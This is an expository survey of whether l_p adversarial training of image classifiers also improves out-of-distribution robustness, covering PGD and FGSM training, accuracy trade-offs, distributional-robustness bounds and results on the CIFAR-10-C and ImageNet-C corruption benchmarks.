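# Does l_p adversarial training improve out-of-distribution robustness?

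## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known since about 2013 that an attacker can change the class a network assigns by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples with their original labels. Researchers measure the size of an alteration with a norm from the l_p family. A network has l_p robustness on a picture if it still classifies the picture correctly after any alteration up to a chosen size.

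Some researchers think that l_p robustness also helps on data unlike the training data, even when no attacker has altered it. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) write that l_p robustness "can lead to many other desirable properties", and they name out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness first. They report no experiment of their own on this, but cite Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020), on detecting inputs that belong to no known class, and Setlur and colleagues (2022), on features that match the label in the training data but are not a reliable guide to it. The same sentence also lists transfer learning, interpretability, generalisation and several other benefits, each with citations. The table summarising their views uses "leads to" instead of "can lead to", which is a stronger claim because it requires the benefit to occur regularly rather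 than in at least one case.

### Why the claim matters to the defence of l_p research

Mangal and colleagues are defending research on certification, meaning mathematical proof that no alteration within a given size changes a classifier's answer. Most of that research assumes an attacker who makes small, norm-bounded changes, and the assumption has critics. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called the defences of the time answers to "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. In one of their counterexamples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic system that looks for copyrighted video. He doesn't have to keep his changes small, and can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to see the fight. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021),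 in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, were milder in their criticism. They said that simplified problems help research progress, but that researchers should work on broader definitions of robustness and avoid relying too heavily on one simplification.

Mangal and colleagues restate the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is both too weak, since real attackers accept no such limit, and too strong, since he needs complete control over every pixel that reaches the model. Part of their reply concerns security. They call l_p robustness a minimal requirement, because a model that fails against tiny changes will hardly be safe against large ones. They also point out that its methods extend to other changes, for instance by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the pixel values, and that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" formally enough to prove anything about it. Sceptics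 such as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grant some of this. In *Position*, they describe l_p robustness as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved, but also as a meaningful condition for robustness, necessary though not sufficient.

The appeal to side benefits is a different sort of reply because it doesn't assume an attacker. If adversarial training makes classifiers better on shifted data, it is worth doing even where nobody attacks them. Among the critics, Gilmer and colleagues expressly exempt work on perturbations motivated by generalisation rather than security. So the OOD claim is important to the argument, although the case for l_p robustness as a security minimum doesn't depend on it.

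### Norms, radii and local robustness

To a network, a picture is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to the first. Two norms do most of the work in this literature:

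$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|.$$

The l_2 norm is straight-line distance. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. All perturbations with norm at most ε form a ball of radius ε around the picture.

A perturbation radius must be read together with its norm. The usual l_∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a perturbation with an l_2 length of about 1.74. The usual l_2 radius is 0.5, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each, or change a single value by half the brightness range, which the l_∞ limit would forbid. Neither norm ball captures what people see as similar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory,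 describes the norm ball as a threat model and not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can be a very large change in both norms.

Mangal and colleagues define local robustness as follows. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

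This definition does not use the true label, so a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under the strongest attack they have tried. This is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible attack, since a better attack may lower it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly.

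### How adversarial training works

Standard training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training pictures, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the adversarial version the form that most later work uses:

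$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in the ball that most increases the loss on an image x with label y. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss.

No practical method finds the exact maximum for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l_∞ ball it runs like this:

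1. Add random noise to the picture, small enough to stay inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value would have to move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all values move equally far.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, reset it to the nearest permitted value.
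5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In one line, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

An ordinary training step then updates the network on the resulting picture, with the original label. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 brightness levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. Each weight update therefore needs seven extra gradient computations, which is why adversarial training is slow.

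There is no proof that PGD comes close to the true maximum, only experimental evidence. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step relative of PGD, and the older of the two. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take a single step of full length ε:

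$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

Their reasoning starts from a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. The l_∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n is, so in an image with thousands of values, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. For such a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst case. For a deep network, it comes close only if the loss is nearly linear across the ball. Mądry and colleagues found that assumption adequate at small radii. At large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

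### What it costs in clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Later models do much better on both measures, but they still lose clean accuracy compared with standard models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with standard models, and matched the architecture for all but two. The mean loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 percentage points at l_∞ radius 8/255 and 3.5 points at l_2 radius 0.5. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 8.5 points at l_∞ radius 4/255. The largest mean loss was 17.5 points, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at l_∞ radius 8/255. These figures are approximate, because about half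 the matches use a related architecture where no standard result had been published for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14.0 points. The comparison also includes no robust model newer than 2024.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a small model in which a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of d weak features is the label times a small number η plus random noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on it. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that average to the wrong side, and the classifier is then nearly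 always wrong. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly moves, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − κ in this setting has robust accuracy of at most 19κ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. They also report an exception in real data, where adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, most visibly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

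Mangal and colleagues reject the model as a guide to real images because it allows two identical inputs to carry different labels, whereas the classes in standard image datasets appear to be well separated. If differently labelled inputs are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness at radius ε exists. That seems right, but it shows only that such a classifier exists, while Bunzel's figures are for the classifiers that training has produced so far. In OOD comparisons, a robust model that starts 8 points behind a standard one has to lose 8 points fewer on the shifted data to match it.

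### Four things that "OOD robustness" can mean

Mangal and colleagues don't say which kind of out-of-distribution data they mean, and researchers use the term for at least four different tests. Their example of a bad classifier, which has learned to treat a tennis ball as a sign of a dog, helps to tell the tests apart. Suppose someone trains a cat-and-dog classifier on photographs in which many of the dogs but none of the cats appear with a tennis ball.

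| Test | What the classifier now receives | A good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under common corruptions | The usual test photographs with added noise, blur, fog or heavy compression | The right label |
| Accuracy under natural distribution shift | New photographs of cats and dogs from another country, a later year or other cameras | The right label |
| Accuracy once a spurious correlation breaks | Cats with tennis balls, dogs without | The right label |
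| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | A horse | Low confidence, or a warning |

If the classifier relies heavily on the ball, its accuracy under corruptions may be excellent, because a bright ball is a large, even patch of colour that stays visible through noise and moderate blur. It may also do well on photographs from another country where people also throw tennis balls for their dogs, but it will label a cat with a ball as a dog.

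If we retrain the classifier on photographs without balls, it has to use ears and muzzles, and it classifies the cat correctly. It may still label a horse "dog" with 99% confidence, because its two output probabilities must add up to one and it was not trained to split them evenly on unfamiliar animals. Adversarial training on cats and dogs does not obviously help here, because a classifier that labels every picture in the l_p ball around the horse "dog" is locally robust at the horse by the definition above.

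Detection also uses a different score from the other tests. A horse has no correct label when the only choices are "cat" and "dog", so accuracy is undefined. Researchers instead measure how well the classifier's confidence separates unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones. A gain on that measure doesn't imply a gain in accuracy on blurred cats, or vice versa.

### Side effect or aim

Much of the evidence people cite for the claim comes from two different kinds of experiment. In one kind, researchers train a network for l_p robustness, change nothing else, and then measure some other property. Tsipras and colleagues did this and found that what their robust networks had learned agreed better with human perception. They called such results "unexpected benefits". An OOD gain found this way would be a side effect of l_p robustness, which is what Mangal and colleagues assert.

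In the other kind, researchers use adversarial perturbations for a different goal from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues did this as early as 2014. They trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, and their network's error on clean MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews uses for adversarial robustness beyond security and includes perturbations outside the l_p family, which can serve a more general kind of robustness. A designer with such a goal can choose the radius, loss and kind of perturbation to suit it, and the trained network may or may not resist l_p attacks.

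The MNIST result shows how easily the two can be confused. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger network with the same mixture, its error on FGSM examples also fell, from 89.4% to 17.9%, so l_p robustness and generalisation appeared to improve together. But FGSM is a one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues later found that training on FGSM examples at a large radius can leave a network defenceless against PGD. The gain on clean digits is real either way, but the network would have to be tested against a stronger attack before that gain could be credited to l_p robustness.

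## Why resistance to small perturbations might carry over to shifted data

The theoretical argument for the claim rests on a theorem. A network's average loss against an attacker who alters every picture by up to ε equals its loss on the worst distribution of pictures within distance ε of the original one, for a suitable distance between distributions. So if the data change only slightly, l_p robustness limits the damage, whatever caused the change. The argument assumes that real changes in data are small in this sense, which is doubtful.

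### Perturbed pictures and shifted distributions

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible picture, and a dataset is a sample from one. Let P₀ be the distribution behind the training pictures and P the one behind the shifted pictures. To measure how far apart they are, pair the pictures of P₀ with those of P so that the pairs exhaust both distributions. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling. The infinity-Wasserstein distance looks only at the pair that is furthest apart, and takes the coupling that makes this pair as close as possible:

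$$W_\infty(P_0,P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|_p.$$

Here π ranges over all couplings, and "ess sup" means the largest value, ignoring cases of probability zero. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) gives a plainer version, in which two distributions are within ε of each other if some coupling moves no point further than ε.

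Suppose P₀ consists of one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, each with probability one half. A distribution P inside the ball can replace the cat photograph with a slightly darker copy, or with a mixture of darker and noisier copies, if each copy is within ε of the original. P cannot show the cat 60% of the time, because that would require moving a tenth of the probability from the dog photograph to the cat photograph, and the two are more than ε apart.

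With f(x) for the network's loss on picture x, the equality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} f(x+\delta)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[f(x)].$$

The left side is the quantity that adversarial training minimises, taken over the whole distribution instead of the training set. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove the equality for the l_∞ norm in two steps, which work for other norms too:

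1. Replace every picture by its worst perturbation. The new pictures form a distribution in which nothing has moved further than ε, so it lies inside the ball, and its average loss equals the left side. The right side is therefore at least as large as the left.
2. Now take any P inside the ball. Its coupling pairs each shifted picture x′ with an original x at most ε away, so the loss at x′ cannot exceed the worst loss in the ball around x. Averaging over the pairs shows that the right side is at most as large as the left.

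The result is older than this proof. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains it as a lemma, and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) credits a version of it to Staib and Jegelka.

The argument holds only if every picture keeps its label when it is perturbed. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) enforce this in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* by assigning an infinite transport cost to any change of label. A distribution with different class proportions therefore lies outside the Wasserstein ball at every radius, even if the pictures themselves do not change.

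The bound also concerns a network's accuracy under the worst shift in the ball, whereas an OOD benchmark tests one particular shift. If f is 1 for a misclassified picture and 0 otherwise, the lowest accuracy over all shifts inside the ball equals the network's true robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD, so some shift inside its ball lowers its accuracy to 45.8% or less. A standard network's worst-case accuracy is much lower, but its clean accuracy is higher, and it may well beat the robust network on a shift that no attacker designed.

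### From the equality to a guarantee

Sinha and colleagues were early to turn this kind of reasoning into a training method. They measure the distance between distributions by the average squared movement of the pictures, so a few pictures may move a long way if the others stay put. Their attacker has no fixed limit and instead pays a price γ for movement. Training minimises the average of

$$\phi_\gamma(x_0)=\max_{x}\,\{\,f(x)-\gamma\,\|x-x_0\|_2^2\,\}.$$

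For every γ, the worst average loss over all distributions within distance ρ is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ. Computing φ_γ therefore gives a certificate for all those distributions at once, up to sampling error. If the loss is smooth and γ is large, the function maximized to compute φ_γ has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. By contrast, PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss inside a fixed ball.

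When γ is large, the attacker makes only small perturbations, so the method certifies only small to moderate robustness. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues' network kept at least 99% clean accuracy and withstood small PGD attacks better than the networks they trained with other methods, but it did worse than some of them against large perturbations. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling error may be too large for security-critical applications, since it grows with the dimension and the capacity of the network.

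Yi and colleagues drop the price and start from robustness itself, however the network acquired it. They call a network input-robust at radius r and level η if

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)|\;\le\;\eta,$$

that is, if an attacker can change its loss on the n training pictures by no more than η on average. They assume that the training pictures are independent draws from P₀, that all pictures lie in a bounded region, and that the loss is continuous and never exceeds some number M. Their theorem says that if the network is input-robust at radius 2r and level η, then with probability at least 1 − τ its worst average loss over the W_∞ ball of radius r differs from its training loss by at most

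$$\eta+M\sqrt{\frac{N\log 2+2\log(1/\tau)}{n}},\qquad N=(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}.$$

Here d is the number of values in a picture, and D is the largest l_1 distance between any two pictures. The l_1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two pictures' values.

The proof divides the space of images into N cells, none wider than r. A shifted image lies within r of some unshifted image, which lies within r of any training image in the same cell. The shifted image is therefore at most 2r from that training image, and the network is robust within that distance. The square root term accounts for the fact that the share of training images in a cell may differ from the cell's true probability.

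The bound does not grow with the size of the network, as Yi and colleagues point out, but it does grow with the number of cells, which is enormous for real pictures. If a CIFAR-10 network is input-robust at l_∞ radius 8/255, then r is 4/255. D could be as large as 3,072, the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. Even if D were only 100, the exponent would exceed 800,000, so N would be 6,144 raised to a power above 800,000, compared with 50,000 training pictures. The bound is then far larger than M and rules nothing out. It is useful only qualitatively, for showing that more robustness and more data both help. A better way to get an actual number is to certify robust accuracy on fresh test pictures and apply the equality directly. With 10,000 test pictures, the sampling error is about one percentage point.

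A companion theorem covers distributions where r limits how far images move on average (in the squared sense), rather than the farthest any image moves. It requires robustness at radius 2r/η. Yi and colleagues observe that as η shrinks, a ball of that radius eventually covers all the data, so the network's output must be almost constant. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* likewise finds that requiring robustness to average movement is stricter than requiring it to maximum movement.

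Yi and colleagues also prove that adversarial training finds an input-robust network, with an optimisation error that falls roughly as one over the number of training steps. This proof needs much stronger assumptions. The loss must have smooth gradients, every stationary point of training must be a global minimum, and the loss must curve downwards in every direction inside the perturbation ball. They call the last condition reasonable for small perturbations. But their image network, a ResNet34, uses ReLU units, which make it piecewise linear, and within each linear piece the usual cross-entropy loss curves upwards or is flat. The link from robustness to shifted data doesn't depend on this proof, because it doesn't matter why training produced a robust network.

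### The experiments on pictures and text

To test the prediction, Yi and colleagues trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and evaluated them on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. These benchmarks corrupt the original test images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. The adversarial training used small perturbation radii. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 2/255 in l_∞, a quarter of the usual value, and about 0.17 in l_2, a third of the usual value.

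| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C, strongest level | ImageNet clean | ImageNet-C, all levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.8% | 57.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial, l_2 | 94.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, l_∞ | 93.5% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 33.4% |

The gain on CIFAR-10-C is large, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The ImageNet-C gain deserves less weight because the standard network's 15.0% accuracy looks too low. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports 38.8% on the released ImageNet-C files for a standard Inception v3, which is higher than either adversarially trained network in the table. Inception v3 is a different architecture, but its clean accuracy was less than two points above the standard network's.

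As Yi and colleagues increased the radius, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C first rose and then fell. They attribute this to a trade-off between the two parts of the adversarial loss, in which a larger radius improves robustness but eventually reduces clean accuracy too much. Some corruptions did not follow the average. Under the strongest fog, accuracy fell from 67.0% for the standard network to 41.0% for the l_∞ network, and under the strongest contrast change it fell from 36.8% to 16.1%.

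The text experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, so Yi and colleagues perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They fine-tuned BERT on one kind of text and tested it on another. When fine-tuned on short expert film reviews, it judged the sentiment of long amateur reviews with 90.1% accuracy after standard training and 91.5% after l_2 adversarial training. When the two kinds of review were swapped, adversarial training raised accuracy from 87.0% to 88.5%. It also raised accuracy at recognising logical entailment from 82.5% to 83.8% when the model was trained on telephone conversations and tested on letters. On a third task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for one pair of text sources and fell slightly for two others.

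These gains are only one or two points, reported without error bars. The theorem doesn't explain them well, because the difference between a one-line review and a page of amateur prose is not a small change to each word's embedding. In-distribution accuracy also rose in some of these comparisons, so part of the gain may be a general improvement in training. Yi and colleagues allow for this by reporting the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text, which usually narrowed.

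In a last experiment, they pretrained models on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 70.7% after adversarial pretraining and 69.7% after standard pretraining. Their theorem for this case adds a penalty of up to 2M, in proportion to how little the two distributions overlap. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images hardly overlap, so here too the measured benefit occurs where the bound is too loose to be informative.

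### How far real shifts lie outside the ball

The same is true of corruptions, as a calculation for CIFAR-10 shows. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a picture. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 0.01 each, so its length is close to

$$0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.54.$$

The usual l_2 training radius is 0.5, about an eleventh of that. The table also includes brightening the whole image by the same 0.1.

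| Perturbation | l_2 length | Largest change to one value, in steps of 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of usual l_2 training | 0.5 | 127 |
| Limit of usual l_∞ training | 1.74 | 8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 5.54 | about 94 |
| Uniform brightening by 0.1 | 5.54 | 25.5 |

Both changes exceed both limits. The strongest Gaussian noise that fits in the l_2 ball is hard to see, with a standard deviation of about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps.

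The noisy distribution lies about 5.5 from the clean one, even though a coupling can pair a noisy picture with a clean picture other than its own original. A random noise pattern is almost exactly perpendicular to the difference between any two clean pictures, so by Pythagoras any other clean picture is further from the noisy one than the original is.

Measuring average instead of maximum movement doesn't rescue the guarantee. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves a simple bound of this type. If pictures move by μ on average, then

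$$\text{risk after the shift}\;\le\;\text{adversarial risk at radius } R+\frac{\mu}{R},$$

because at most a share μ/R of them can have moved further than R. With μ = 5.54 and R = 0.5, the last term is 11, and a risk can't exceed 1 anyway. To bring that term down to 0.1, average movement would have to be 0.05, for example because one picture in ten moved by 0.5 and the rest stayed where they were.

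Photographs from new sources are even further from the training data. Yi and colleagues say their results don't apply to ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, because most of the pixels change.

### Why noise robustness can follow anyway

The guarantee is a sufficient condition, and a network may do well on noise that lies far outside its ball. The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat surface. Let a picture lie at l_2 distance r from this boundary, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Adding noise n changes the answer only if the part of n along u exceeds r. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, regardless of how many values the picture has. So

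$$\Pr(\text{error})=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the error probability is Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, eleven times the distance to the boundary, but it is spread over 3,072 directions, and its component along u is typically only about 0.1. The error rate rises to 1% at a distance of 0.23 and 16% at 0.1. A training method that moves the boundary from 0.23 to 0.5 therefore nearly eliminates errors under this noise, even though the perturbations used in training were never this large.

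Ford and colleagues base their argument on this relation, which they say Fawzi and colleagues had observed earlier. They mostly use it in reverse, inferring the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a linear model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, there must be an error at distance 0.23 from that input, more than twenty times closer than the noisy copies. They argue that small adversarial perturbations should therefore be expected in any model that makes mistakes in noise.

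The brightness change has the same length as the noise, but all of it points one way. If θ is the angle between that direction and u, the picture moves 5.54 cos θ towards the boundary, and it crosses when

$$\cos\theta>\frac{0.5}{5.54}\approx 0.09,$$

or at any angle below about 85 degrees. If u were a random direction, its cosine with the brightness direction would have a standard deviation of 1/√3072, about 0.018, and 0.09 would be five standard deviations out. The brightness change would then be as harmless as the noise. But training chooses u, and a classifier that relies even slightly on overall brightness, say because its ships appear against pale skies, can exceed 0.09 with ease. An l_2 radius of 0.5 gives no protection there. What decides the outcome for a systematic change is its alignment with the features the classifier uses, on which the radius alone places no useful limit.

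### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so the argument from noise fails without some assumption about the boundary's shape. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within an l_2 distance of 0.5 from a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. It would have perfect l_2 robustness at the usual radius but misclassify almost every noisy copy, because those lie at a distance of 5.5.

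Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for a decision boundary of any shape, if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The bound is exact when the boundary is flat. So if the median distance is at least 0.5 at σ = 0.1, at most 3 in 10 million noisy copies are errors. But this result requires robustness around noisy copies, and adversarial training enforces it around clean pictures, so the inequality alone does not show that adversarial training helps with noise.

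Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the linear case. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and used PGD to search for the nearest error. In a linear model, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. Most images came close to this ratio, for standard and noise-trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both the distance to the nearest error and the noise that an image could withstand. Several published defences that only hindered gradient-based attacks, without removing the errors, did not improve robustness to noise.

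The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line. It gained less against noise than the l_2 distance to its nearest errors would suggest. Training on noise had a larger effect on noise tolerance and a smaller one on distance. The boundary with one class can also look flat while the boundary with another is much closer. On a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues predicted an error towards one dog breed at a distance of 0.246 and found it at 0.189, but an attack that could choose any class found an error at 0.024.

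The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a counterexample. It resists small l_∞ perturbations, but Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2% under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. Under pepper noise, which corrupts scattered single pixels, it scored 27.5% and the standard network scored 81.4%. This is probably because the adversarially trained network learned to threshold its input. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a cut-off at 0.5, for instance, removes every smaller change. But Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about one dark pixel in twenty above that cut-off, and thresholding then makes the perturbation worse by turning those pixels fully white.

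Adversarial training also reduced accuracy under some systematic changes to CIFAR-10 images. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest contrast change and from 76.6% to 44.2% under the strongest fog. Yi and colleagues, who saw the same pattern, suspect that these corruptions narrow the range of pixel values, so that a perturbation of fixed size becomes large relative to that range. They recommend a smaller training radius for such cases, and their experiments with different radii support this.

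## Noise, blur and weather effects

Adversarial training makes networks more accurate on corrupted images, provided the perturbation radius is well below those researchers use for security. On CIFAR-10-C, the best l_2 radius raises a small network's accuracy from 74.6% to 83.4%. Two thirds of that gain comes from three kinds of noise. On ImageNet photographs, the gain is only about one percentage point. Several methods that randomly alter the training images work better on both datasets, although combining them with adversarial training can improve accuracy slightly further.

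### How the corruption benchmarks work

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the two benchmarks that Yi and colleagues used. The 15 corruptions fall into four categories, and each has five levels of severity.

| Category | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors) |
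| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how a network performs on corruptions it has not seen. They supply one extra corruption per category for further experiments. Unlike robust accuracy, a score on these benchmarks is an average over corruptions that do not depend on the network.

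The simplest score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend a different one, the mean corruption error (mCE), because some corruptions are harder than others. If E is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\,\text{base}}_{s,c}},$$

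and the mCE is the mean over the 15 corruptions, usually times 100. The baseline for ImageNet-C is AlexNet, an early deep network, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

Adversarial training can improve average accuracy while worsening the mCE. On CIFAR-10-C, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports an average accuracy of 77.3% for a standard network and about 81% for an adversarially trained one. But with the standard network as the baseline, the mCE got worse, from 100 to 108. Adversarial training reduced the error under shot noise from 32.3% to 17.3% and raised it under fog from 10.0% to 27.4%. These changes nearly cancel in the average. The mCE, however, divides each error by the standard network's error on the same corruption, so shot noise counts as 0.53 and fog, where the standard network's error was small,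 counts as 2.73. The figures below are average accuracies unless the text says otherwise, and they make adversarial training look better than the mCE would.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every picture has some compression damage on top of the named corruption. Some researchers apply the corruptions in memory instead, which usually gives higher accuracy. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions also don't cover everything that can happen to a photograph. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that occlusions, translations and rotations are missing.

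### Why the early results disagreed

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C. They tested networks that other groups had trained to resist l_∞ attacks. A ResNet-50 reached 39.2% accuracy with standard training and 29.1% with adversarial training, while a ResNet-152 reached 45.0% with standard training and 35.0% with adversarial training. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, found almost no effect. Averaged over four architectures, adversarial training lowered the error from 29.0% to 27.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C.

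Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the radius. Earlier researchers had mostly taken robust networks off the shelf, and their makers had chosen the radius for security. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks, mostly ResNet-18s, at a range of radii. With l_∞ training at the usual 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below that of the standard network. At 1/255 it was 82.7%. The l_2 sweep has the same shape:

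| l_2 training radius | 0 (standard) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

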